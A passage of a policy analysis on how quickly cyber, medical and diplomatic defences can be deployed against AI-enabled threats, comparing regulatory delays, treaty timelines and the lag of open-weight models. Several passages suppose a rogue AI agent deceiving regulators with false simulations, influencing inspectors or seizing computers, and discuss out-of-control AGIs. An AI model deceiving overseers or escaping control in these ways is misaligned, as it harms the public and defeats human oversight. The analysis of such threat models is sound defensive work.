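Medical devices have the most generous exemption. Under FDA guidance, a manufacturer usually doesn't need new clearance for a change that only strengthens security and has no other effect on the device, though it still has to test and document the change. If the fix also alters how an infusion pump calculates a dose, the manufacturer may need new clearance. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. A rewrite in Rust could well need clearance because it changes far more than a patch. The exemption therefore covers individual fixes much better than the large rewrites that AI has made easier.

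Aircraft software follows a standard called DO-178C, which sorts programs into five levels by the harm a failure could cause. At the highest level, developers have to meet 71 objectives. One requires tests showing that every condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself. After modifying a program, engineers work out which parts could be affected and verify them again. AI can do much of this analysis and write the tests. A supplement to the standard also accepts mathematical proofs in place of some testing.

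The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's airworthiness. Manufacturers can often approve minor changes under procedures the FAA has already accepted. A patch for the cabin entertainment system might count as minor, but a change to the flight controls probably wouldn't.

Airlines can act quickly when an approved alternative exists. In November 2025 Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer on its A320 family. About 6,000 aircraft needed a fix, and airlines fixed nearly all of them within days, mostly by reinstalling an earlier version of the software. That version was already approved, so nobody had to gather new evidence. Reinstalling an older version fixes a security flaw only if that version doesn't have the same flaw, and many flaws are decades old.

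The operator of an American nuclear plant first checks a proposed change against eight criteria, such as whether it could make an accident more than minimally more likely or create a new kind of accident. If the change meets none of them and doesn't alter the plant's technical specifications, the operator can go ahead without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Otherwise the operator needs a licence amendment, which can take about a year. A patch to an office computer meets none of the criteria, but a change to the software that shuts down the reactor may meet several. The operator may also have to wait to install it until a refuelling stop, which comes every 18 to 24 months.

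For most security patches, the manufacturer's own testing and the wait for a safe time to install cause more delay than regulatory approval. Formal approval matters most for systems where a mistake would do the most harm.

### AI in regulators' offices

Regulators have begun to use AI, but there is little good evidence on how much it speeds up their decisions. In May 2025 the FDA said it had finished its first trial of AI in scientific review, and one official said some tasks that used to take three days now took minutes. The next month the agency gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa. Some employees later told CNN that Elsa had invented studies that didn't exist, so reviewers had to check its answers.

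AI speeds up only part of a review, which also includes waiting for companies to answer questions. If AI-assisted tasks made up 30% of a 12-month review and became 20 times faster, the review would still take about 8.6 months.

In 2025 the British government said the average time to approve a clinical trial had fallen from 91 days to 41, which it attributed to AI and other reforms. It is unclear how much of the reduction came from AI.

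The FDA has also shown that an agency can speed up reviews by reorganising them. Under a voucher scheme launched in 2025, it aims to decide on selected drugs in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. Companies submit parts of the application early, and a team of senior reviewers considers the drug together. The scheme would be hard to extend to every drug because the selected ones get more of the reviewers' attention.

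AI will probably also increase the number of applications for approval. Amodei expects AI to produce many more drug candidates and warns that, without reform, they will "jam or overload" the system.

AI can also reduce the evidence that companies need to gather. In March 2025 the European Medicines Agency accepted an AI tool that helps pathologists read liver biopsies in trials of drugs for fatty liver disease. More consistent readings could allow smaller trials. Amodei wants regulators to set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity, AI-chosen doses and simulated control groups, so that companies can drop the older tests as soon as the new methods work.

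### Ways to approve defences faster

The reforms that would help most in a pandemic remove different parts of the delay.

| Reform | What it saves | An example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform approval | Repeating tests of a familiar technology | Moderna's update for the omicron variant | A new virus may still need an efficacy trial |
| Human challenge trials | Waiting for natural infections | A cholera vaccine licensed in 2016 | Too dangerous for many diseases |
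| Approval from animal evidence | Efficacy trials in people | The smallpox drug tecovirimat, 2018 | Results in animals can mislead |
| Emergency plans approved in advance | Writing and approving protocols during an outbreak | Planned updates to AI medical devices | The plan may not fit the threat |

Platform approval lets a company reuse evidence about a technology when it changes only the target. CEPI reports that Moderna took nine weeks to get its omicron update from strain change to approval. But regulators already knew a great deal about how COVID-19 vaccines protected people. Familiar technologies also helped the Bundibugyo vaccines reach trials quickly, but researchers still had to find out whether those vaccines prevented the disease.

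In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, so they can get an answer from perhaps 100 people within weeks, without waiting for an outbreak. British researchers ran the first such study for COVID-19, but they didn't give volunteers the virus until March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. They had needed time to prepare the virus and find a safe dose. A challenge trial would be very hard to justify for an engineered pathogen with no treatment, or for a disease like Bundibugyo, which has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections. Volunteers are also usually young and healthy, so the results may not apply to older people.

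The FDA can approve a product from animal studies when a trial in people would be unethical or impractical. This could let defenders get a treatment approved before an attack, when nobody has the disease. Tecovirimat, approved this way for smallpox, protected animals very well. When researchers later tested it in people with mpox, a related disease, it didn't heal sores any faster than a placebo. The drug might still work against smallpox, but the result shows how uncertain animal evidence can be.

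Approving emergency plans in advance seems the most useful of these reforms, because it doesn't require weaker evidence. Regulators and ethics committees would agree on a trial's protocol, measures of success and stopping rules, then fill in the name of the virus when an outbreak begins. If such a plan had let the Ervebo trial start on day 30 instead of day 162, it would have saved 132 days, more than six times what instant design and review would have saved Moderna. It probably couldn't have saved more than that, since researchers also had to consider whether Ervebo was worth testing and how to work safely in a conflict zone.

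The FDA already uses a similar idea for AI-enabled medical devices. A manufacturer can get approval for a list of future changes, together with the tests each must pass, and then make those changes without applying again. Regulators could extend this to urgent security fixes in aircraft and nuclear plants, at least for those that engineers can describe beforehand.

### The case for slower testing

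Amodei argues that regulators are sceptical because most drug candidates used to fail, and that AI will produce better ones. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and many of those looked promising in animals. AI may improve on that record, but regulators need trial results to know whether it has. To settle the question, developers could register an AI's predictions before each trial, and regulators could drop a test once the predictions had matched its results often enough.

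A faulty vaccine can also reach many people before anyone notices. In April 1955 the US government licensed the first polio vaccine within hours of hearing that its trial had succeeded. Some batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Closer checks on manufacturing could have prevented this.

Longer trials are less useful for catching very rare harms. If 15,000 people receive a vaccine and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as one in 5,000, or 20,000 cases among 100 million people. Halving that upper limit would require doubling the number of people in the trial. Authorities can find such harms sooner by monitoring people after authorisation, which AI could make much faster, and by vaccinating those at greatest risk first.

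Safety reviews can miss dangerous faults when they rely too heavily on the manufacturer, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft's flight-control software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and the FAA had left much of the assessment to Boeing. Two crashes killed 346 people. The agency then grounded the aircraft for 20 months while Boeing changed the software and regulators examined it. A more thorough initial review would have taken far less time.

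Independent tests also matter if people can't fully trust the AI that designed a product. A rogue agent could recommend a vaccine that doesn't work, or supply a simulation that hides the vaccine's side effects. A trial in which doctors examine real patients can expose either problem, even if nobody understands the agent's reasoning. Regulators can safely use AI to shorten the paperwork around such a trial, but accepting a model's prediction in place of the trial would be much riskier.

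## Coordination between countries

A regulator can approve a vaccine for its own country, but some defences depend on what other countries do. Agreements between governments often take years, so defenders need to know which defences have to wait for an agreement.

### When a defence needs other countries

A country can secure its own water plants without anyone else's consent. It may buy the controllers abroad and use a foreign AI model to look for flaws, but the plants become safer even if no other country does the same.

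Disease monitoring gets more valuable as more countries join. Suppose an outbreak is equally likely to start in any of 100 countries, and a country detects its own outbreaks early only if it has good monitoring. If 20 countries have good monitoring, the world has a 20% chance of an early warning, and each additional country adds one percentage point.

A single country can undermine the screening of synthetic DNA orders, because someone who wants to build a dangerous virus needs only one supplier that doesn't check. If 20 countries have DNA suppliers and each country has an independent 95% chance of enforcing the checks, the chance that all of them do is only about 36%. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Rules against renting computing power to unidentified customers have the same weakness, because a rogue agent could rent it wherever the rules don't apply.

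Only some defences have to wait for an international agreement. A government can start protecting its own water plants today, and a few countries can share disease data and let others join later. But defenders can't rely on DNA screening until every country with DNA suppliers enforces it.

### The steps of an agreement

Signing a treaty usually shows only that a government intends to join. To be bound by the treaty, the country must also ratify it, which often requires a vote in parliament. The treaty takes effect when enough countries have ratified it. The table compares a treaty known for its speed, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, with the WHO Pandemic Agreement.

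| Step | What happens | Montreal Protocol | WHO Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Governments accept that they need to act together | 1974–1985 | 2020–2021 |
| Mandate | They decide what to negotiate and by when | March 1985 | December 2021 |
| Drafting | Officials write a text to work from | From December 1986 | First full draft in February 2023 |
| Bargaining | Governments settle their differences | Until September 1987 | Main text until May 2025, annex unfinished |
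| Signature | Governments declare that they intend to join | 16 September 1987 | Waiting for the annex |
| Ratification | Countries bind themselves | In force on 1 January 1989 | Waiting for the annex |
| Domestic law | Each country makes its companies comply | First limits from July 1989 | Not started |
| Verification | Members check one another | Yearly reports on production and trade | Not started |

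### Where the time went in the Montreal Protocol

Countries signed the Montreal Protocol about nine months after talks on it began, and ratification took another 15 months. But scientists had warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. Governments then spent three years negotiating a convention that committed them to cooperate but set no limits on CFCs. The first limits took effect 15 years after the warning.

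Several things made the bargaining easier. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The first target was modest, a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s, and developing countries got ten extra years. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying it again, and they first did so in 1990. Adding new chemicals requires ratification, and the United States did not ratify a 2016 amendment on refrigerant gases until 2022.

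### Where the time went in the Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members planned to finish the Pandemic Agreement by May 2024. They adopted it a year late, on 20 May 2025, as a WHO overview records, and left one of the hardest parts to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing (PABS). Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would get a fair share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. WHO (2026) explained in May that countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

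A dispute over sharing samples has held up a response before. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a deadly bird flu after learning that a foreign company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. WHO's members took until 2011 to agree on rules for sharing flu viruses.

The annex was due in May 2026, and the chair of the talks had expected negotiators to draft and negotiate a first version in November and December 2025, according to WHO. In March 2026 the negotiators added an extra round at the end of April (WHO, 2026), and on 1 May they asked for more time. Three weeks later WHO's governing assembly gave them another year. On 13 November the negotiators were still working on the annex and aiming for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

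Most of this time passed between meetings. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, lists six rounds of meetings between 3 November 2025 and 1 May 2026, which took up 30 of the 180 days. Between rounds, diplomats consult their governments and allies, and officials revise the text.

The disagreements are about money and control. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival proposals. The Africa Group wants countries that provide samples to keep control of them and of the raw data, and users to accept binding obligations early. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, with more flexible access. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, binding contracts, and permanent identifiers for tracing each sample and its genetic data.

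More than 80 countries had submitted draft contracts by December 2025. These countries want companies to promise benefits before getting access to a pathogen. The EU and other industrialised countries reply that imposing full obligations on early research could slow it and drive scientists to other sources. Both sides have a reasonable case. Poor countries waited a long time for COVID-19 vaccines, and a promise made after an outbreak begins is hard to enforce. But a university laboratory that only wants to study a virus may be unable to promise vaccines.

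Accounts of the mood at the September talks differ. The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that "ideological polarisation" over access to pathogens could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). A few days later, developing countries united in demanding binding contracts with drug companies (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). But delegates told the campaign group Third World Network that the talks were calm and that positions were converging (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Delegates had still not agreed on a definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential", and a few delegations saw no reason to rush.

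If the assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and ratification takes as long as it did for the Montreal Protocol, the agreement will take effect around September 2028, almost seven years after governments decided to negotiate it. Ratification may take longer, because the agreement needs 60 ratifications and the Montreal Protocol needed 11. The United States, home to many of the largest vaccine makers, withdrew from the talks in January 2025.

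### What AI can shorten

AI can translate a proposal into all six official UN languages within minutes, compare it with earlier drafts and suggest wording that combines them. This would especially help small delegations, which may have two or three people to follow several meetings at once. If faster preparation had halved the gaps between the six PABS rounds, the same 30 days of talks would have fitted into 105 days instead of 180. It is less clear whether they would have produced an agreement, since the governments would still have disagreed about contracts.

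AI can also search for trades. Suppose a country with samples wants 15% of the vaccine doses and the vaccine makers' governments offer 10%. By modelling both sides' priorities, AI might find that the first country would accept 10% plus help building a factory, which would cost the other side less than the extra doses.

AI could also speed up monitoring. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. AI could analyse such data continuously and search trade records for suspicious patterns. A secret training run or a hidden stock of software flaws would be harder to detect, because neither releases a gas that other countries can measure.

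Researchers have tested AI as a mediator or negotiator in several experiments. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *Science* in 2024, helped small groups of people in Britain discuss divisive political questions. Each person wrote down an opinion. The AI wrote several possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one it expected to have the most support. The members criticised this statement, and the AI revised it. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

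Meta's 2022 AI system Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and then all move at once. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. A later analysis attributed its success more to good moves than to persuasive messages. In a competition run by MIT researchers, people wrote instructions for AI agents, which held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents reached more agreements, while dominant agents were good at claiming more of the gains.

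These results suggest that AI can help people find common ground and bargain well. But members of the public had nothing to lose by endorsing a group statement, and a player in a game can accept a deal without a parliament's approval. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, February 2026), still listed as an open question what AI would need to surpass people at negotiation tactics. It counted improved diplomacy among the possible benefits.

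### Why agreements would still be slow

AI can't find a compromise if the least one side will accept is more than the other will give. Even when a deal would benefit both, each side has a reason to exaggerate its demands, which can prevent the deal. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every mutually beneficial sale takes place. A more intelligent mediator would face the same limit unless it could find out what each side really wanted, and governments would probably refuse to let it.

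Distrust also makes verification difficult. From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated inspections for the treaty that bans biological weapons. The United States rejected the draft because it thought inspections would miss violations and expose commercial and military secrets. An AI inspector that reported only violations might reduce the worry about secrets, but each government would have to trust whoever built it. A rogue agent that influenced the inspector, or the negotiators' AI advisers, could do great damage.

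Ratification depends on political calendars. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and an election can remove a majority that took years to build. AI can brief every senator, but it can't make them schedule a vote. Amodei points out that even ordinary legislation can take Congress several years, and AI changes enormously in that time. Agreements to gain time by slowing AI development would face the same obstacles.

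### Cooperation without a treaty

Governments don't have to ratify technical standards. Companies in many countries use encryption standards from NIST, a US agency, because their products have to work together. But a standard can still take a long time to write. The work on post-quantum cryptography took a decade.

Countries can also share a database of software flaws. Most of the world uses a catalogue called CVE, which the nonprofit MITRE runs with US government money. In April 2025 the contract came within a day of lapsing before the government extended it, and the EU opened its own database the following month. Sharing unpatched flaws is more sensitive, because a government could use them to attack. Since 2021, China has required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. Other countries may hesitate to share unpatched flaws with China because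 it might pass them to its hackers, and China has the same reason to distrust the United States.

Allies can give one another's defenders access to restricted AI models. Ee and Kraprayoon note that the first members of Project Glasswing were mostly large American companies, although important parts of the world's digital infrastructure are elsewhere. Anthropic later expanded the project to more than 15 countries. OpenAI has proposed extending its programme for trusted defenders to democratic allies over time. In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain was building an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*).

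Such access can begin as soon as a company and its government agree, which makes it much faster than a treaty. But Ee and Kraprayoon warn that credits for using a model are not enough. A foreign water utility also needs tools adapted to its systems and engineers who can help install them. Limiting access to allies leaves other countries' computers easier to attack, so a rogue agent could take them over and use them against everyone else.

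A few companies can protect people in many countries without any agreement between governments. When Google fixes a flaw in Chrome, the update goes to users around the world. Ee and Kraprayoon use the term "keystone" actors for organisations whose software supports many others. They cite the security company Mandiant, which reported that the four most exploited flaws of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of networks. A handful of manufacturers could therefore fix a large share of the problem, although their customers would still have to install the updates.

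Relying on a few suppliers also has risks. Attackers recently hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a software package used by many AI agent frameworks, to steal passwords and keys from anyone who installed it. Governments may also reject foreign security software. In 2024 the United States banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky because it feared Russia could use the software to spy or install malicious code.

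### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Burnham called for urgent international agreement on AI safety. Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, and wants its members to agree to a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles:

- People can tell when an AI is going wrong and step in.
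- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and quickly report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding partly to a letter from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute, though "highly uncertain", warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham also told a parliamentary committee that Britain's cybersecurity agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The figure comes from a transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

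The institute will publish details of proposed standards before the December G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain will take over the presidency. Britain's leaders' summit in Manchester is on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026)), almost a year after Burnham's announcement. If openly available models stay about eight months behind the frontier, anyone could have models as capable as the best of November 2026 by about July 2027, four months before the summit. Burnham has said that waiting until the summit would be too slow, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

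G20 declarations aren't treaties, so leaders could adopt the compact without ratification. Britain has reached this kind of agreement quickly before. It announced the first AI safety summit in June 2023, and by that November the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had endorsed the summit's declaration. But that declaration set no binding limits, and in February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign a similar statement in Paris.

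Keeping AI under human control depends on every developer, since one careless developer could lose control of a dangerous system. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) therefore concludes that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. In September, Stan reported that President Trump rejected global AI rules. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, also lists China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and the tight timetable as obstacles.

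As with CFCs, a few companies make the most advanced products, so the compact could achieve a lot even if only a few governments backed it. Burnham says that even people at the leading AI companies have told him intervention is needed. But DuPont could sell a substitute for CFCs, while an AI company that accepts limits may fall behind its rivals. Independent checks could also meet resistance. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

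Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Any delay to the agreement could therefore delay the law. Drafting the law during the negotiations would save time, though Parliament might have to amend it if the final agreement differed from what the drafters expected.

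Britain can strengthen its own defences in the meantime. The budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A cybersecurity bill would tighten the rules for health, energy and water services and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government will publish a national plan for cyber defence on 9 December, nearly a year before the Manchester summit.

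## How much the slow steps add to the head start

Adding up the delays at each step shows how long a defence takes from start to finish and how much of a head start defenders need.

### Three programmes compared

Three examples give a rough idea of the totals. The first is fixing a serious flaw in widely used server software, which ends when 90% of the affected machines have the patch. The second is replacing 60 vulnerable pump controllers at a water utility. The third is producing a vaccine against a new virus, which ends when half of a country's adults have had a first dose.

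Assume that finding the server flaw takes 30 days without AI. Maintainers then take 14 days to produce a patch, the average for the serious flaws from Anthropic's scans that maintainers had patched by May. Assume also that AI could do the work that takes up seven of those 14 days, and that the other seven are spent waiting for a maintainer's decision. The patch then waits 28 days for a release, the average wait in a project that publishes every eight weeks. Getting it onto 90% of machines takes another 100 days, as in the Qualys data. If those days divide as in the hospital example, 54 go to adapting and testing the patch, 25 to waiting for a maintenance window and 21 to the gradual rollout.

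The controllers take 30 months without AI, or 900 days at 30 days a month. AI can remove at most 135 of those days, mostly from the inventory and the handling of bids. All of the durations are illustrative.

The vaccine follows Moderna's timetable, in which half of US adults had received a first dose 463 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. AI could speed up the two days of design and, by assumption, a month of planning. Officials spent 18 days on their review.

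| Days spent on | Server flaw | Pump controllers | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can speed up | 91 | 135 | 32 |
| Waiting for sign-off | 7 | 30 | 18 |
| Schedules, purchasing rules and required evidence | 53 | 255 | 126 |
| Manufacture, installation and biology | 21 | 480 | 287 |
| Total without AI | 172 | 900 | 463 |

Defenders can also shorten the parts that AI doesn't speed up. For example, they could delegate sign-off to AI, which is assumed here to make the decisions in the second row immediately.

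Emergency approval means something different in each programme. The software's maintainers publish a special release within a day, and administrators install it without waiting for a maintenance window. The utility gets its money in two weeks and chooses a supplier in two more. Regulators authorise the vaccine after early trials, while the large trial continues, as CEPI's 100-day plan allows. The vaccine case assumes that factories can have doses ready correspondingly sooner.

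The slow steps can also begin early. Suppose the servers already have automatic updates that work as well as cPanel's, the utility has suitable controllers in a warehouse, and vaccine developers have tested a vaccine against a related virus and planned the trials. The updates would then reach 90% of the servers in about eight days. The vaccine developers would need 28 days to make a first batch and test its sterility, and 42 days to give volunteers two doses and measure their immune response.

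Each row below adds one measure to those above it. The first number is the total with a speed-up factor of 10. The number in brackets is the floor, the total if AI did its share of the work in no time.

| Total days | Server flaw | Pump controllers | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 172 | 900 | 463 |
| AI | 90 (81) | 779 (765) | 434 (431) |
| AI and delegated sign-off | 83 (74) | 749 (735) | 416 (413) |
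| The same with emergency approval | 31 (22) | 516 (510) | 290 (287) |
| The same with slow steps begun early | 13 (9) | 186 (180) | 191 (191) |

Infinitely fast AI would more than halve the time needed to deal with the server flaw. It would cut the time by only 15% for the controllers and 7% for the vaccine. Nearly all of these savings would come from the first tenfold speed-up. Any further speed-up would save at most nine more days on the flaw, 14 on the controllers and three on the vaccine.

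Delegated sign-off saves the least time in the table, but only because the table follows a single flaw that maintainers treat as urgent. If that flaw first waited 90 days in their queue, the programme would take 180 days with AI, and delegation would save 97 of them. Many of Anthropic's reports have waited longer than 90 days. Delegation therefore matters much more for clearing thousands of flaws than for fixing the worst one.

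Emergency approval saves a lot of time in all three programmes, but it risks causing outages or approving a vaccine that does not work.

The slow steps are also the most likely to take longer than the table allows. A large power transformer takes 128 weeks to arrive, almost as long as the entire controller programme without AI. The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo took 197 days from the declaration of an emergency just to enter an efficacy trial. The server programme counts as finished with one machine in ten still vulnerable.

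### The head start each programme needs

Defenders need a head start as long as the remaining critical path, minus any part they complete before the new capability appears. Suppose the water utility uses AI and has 779 days of work ahead. If it completes 600 days of that work before AI can attack its old controllers, it needs a head start of 179 days. Early work shortens the required head start only if it is on the critical path.

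The last row of the table leaves out the early work. With the warehouse already stocked, the utility needs a head start of 186 days, most of it for sending technicians to the pumping stations.

The vaccine is different because developers can't start on it until they have the virus. If an attacker releases an engineered virus, defenders still have 191 days of work to do on the vaccine, even if they have had better AI for five years. They can use those five years to build factories, test vaccines against related viruses and agree trial protocols, which is how the total fell to 191 days.

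### How far behind attackers are

The best public evidence on the head start comes from open-weight models, which attackers can run without the developer's safeguards. The newest measurement, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It takes an open model's score on a general index of ability and finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached that score. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

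That figure grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached only 64 days earlier. For that level of ability, 64 days is the better estimate of the head start, because attackers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro from the day it was released. Several other major open models were about two to six months behind at launch.

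The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. This lag does little to help defenders, because attackers can download the Chinese model instead.

Open models may be further behind at hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares them on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. The leading open model on the index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag could be shorter now.

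Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. It also reports that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Raschka's figures show no steady narrowing. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at launch in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95.

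Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind US ones are similar or somewhat longer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, or more than a few months ahead of one another.

The server programme takes 90 days with AI alone, which is within most of these estimates but longer than the 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. With emergency approval it takes 31 days, which is within all of them. The controllers take 186 days even with a full warehouse, about the same as the estimated lag in hacking and longer than the general estimates from Raschka and Mozilla. Without the warehouse, they take months longer than any of the estimates.

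Some defenders have more time than these figures suggest. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a company that shares a private model with defenders gives them that extra time. Members of Project Glasswing got extra time this way.

The head start can also be much shorter. A thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has the capability at once, and so does a rogue agent that emerges inside the company. In either case even the 13-day programme would be too slow, and only defences already in place would help. Toner adds that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no head start on the new ability, however long the models had been public.

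### Why the same delay costs more when AI improves faster

A utility that waits six months for its next budget loses six months however fast AI improves, but the faster AI improves, the more attackers can do by the end of that time.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost falls about 3.6-fold (the square root of 13) in six months. An attack that needed $1 million worth of AI when the utility asked for the money would need about $277,000 worth when the board met six months later.

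The price of the same attack would fall to about $270,000 during the 186 days it takes to install controllers from a warehouse, and to about $4,200 during the 779 days it takes to buy and install new ones. Many more people could then afford the attack, and one rich attacker could run it against many more targets. These figures are rough, because the price of a benchmark score may not fall at the same rate as the price of a real attack.

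Progress may also be getting faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it did historically. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the cost also fell twice as fast, it would drop 13-fold during a six-month wait instead of 3.6-fold.

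Faster progress could also shorten the head start. If open-weight developers are 64 days behind and everyone starts to improve twice as fast, they would close the same gap in ability in 32 days. The head start could instead grow if the leading companies keep their best models for their own research and improve faster than the rest. In either case, the controller factory would still need nine months.

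Speeding up a slow step is therefore worth more now than when AI improved slowly. With the cost of a given AI ability falling 13-fold a year, a programme that saves a month on purchasing finishes when attackers must pay about 24% more for that ability than they would a month later.

### What holds defenders back

Drexler expected defenders to prepare unopposed, with resources to spare, once AI services became powerful enough. The table supports this for software, as long as administrators are ready to install the results, but much less for equipment. Even with unlimited AI, the utility's programme takes 765 days if it starts when the capability appears, and every measured lag is well short of two years. Drexler's argument could still hold for equipment, but only if defenders begin the slow work well before they have the advanced services that are supposed to make preparation easy.

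Byrnes (2022) is far more pessimistic. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* argues that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems able to do most intellectual work) would often fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the good AGIs may not have enough resources.

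Two of these obstacles appear in the table, lack of trust as time spent waiting for sign-off and lack of resources as waits for money, factories and technicians. Law adds further delays. For example, a hospital could use a capable AI to patch a supplier's software without waiting for the supplier. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) expect such patches to improve security but raise questions about whether they are correct, whether they work with the rest of the product and who is liable if they fail.

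Once AI does its share of the work ten times faster, the slow parts make up 90% of the time needed for the server flaw and at least 98% for the other two programmes. So Byrnes is right that making the defenders' AI more intelligent would not help much by itself.

But people can shorten most of these delays. The measures in the table cut the server programme from 90 days to 13, and only seven of the 77 days saved come from letting AI make decisions that people now make. A company can publish an emergency release or turn on automatic updates without trusting an AI any more than it does today.

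This weakens the case for the drastic remedies that Byrnes considers, such as stopping anyone from building an AGI or relying on friendly AGIs that people can't correct or switch off. Byrnes thinks ordinary measures such as better cybersecurity and global coordination are unlikely to be enough, but also that the drastic ones are unlikely to happen.

The table isn't a full answer to Byrnes, however. It measures how long it takes to deal with a known weakness, but an AGI could look for one that nobody has thought of, so defenders could complete every programme in the table on time and still lose to a different kind of attack. A country also has thousands of utilities, and an attacker needs only one that hasn't finished the work.

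### A safe end and a dangerous middle

In *The End-State Fallacy*, Dan Lahav, who runs the security company Irregular, accepts that AI may one day check every line of code continuously and patch flaws before attackers can use them. But Lahav thinks it is a mistake to assume that the transition will be as safe as the end state, and argues that AI is currently increasing the ability to attack faster than the ability to defend.

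The server programme shows why this could happen. With a speed-up factor of 10, finding the flaw takes three days and getting the patch onto 90% of machines takes about 51 days. Attackers can study the patch throughout that time, and AI makes that easier. In Lahav's end state, the same patch might install itself within hours. The technology for that largely exists, as cPanel's updates showed, but most organisations haven't set up their systems to use it.

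There is less evidence that attackers are already taking advantage of the difference. In the third quarter of 2026, Rapid7 saw a surge in AI finding flaws but not in attackers exploiting them. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that automation probably helps cyber defence more than attack, but its subtitle refers to short-term opportunities for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders, the same order as Lahav's. The main disagreement is about how bad the short term will be.

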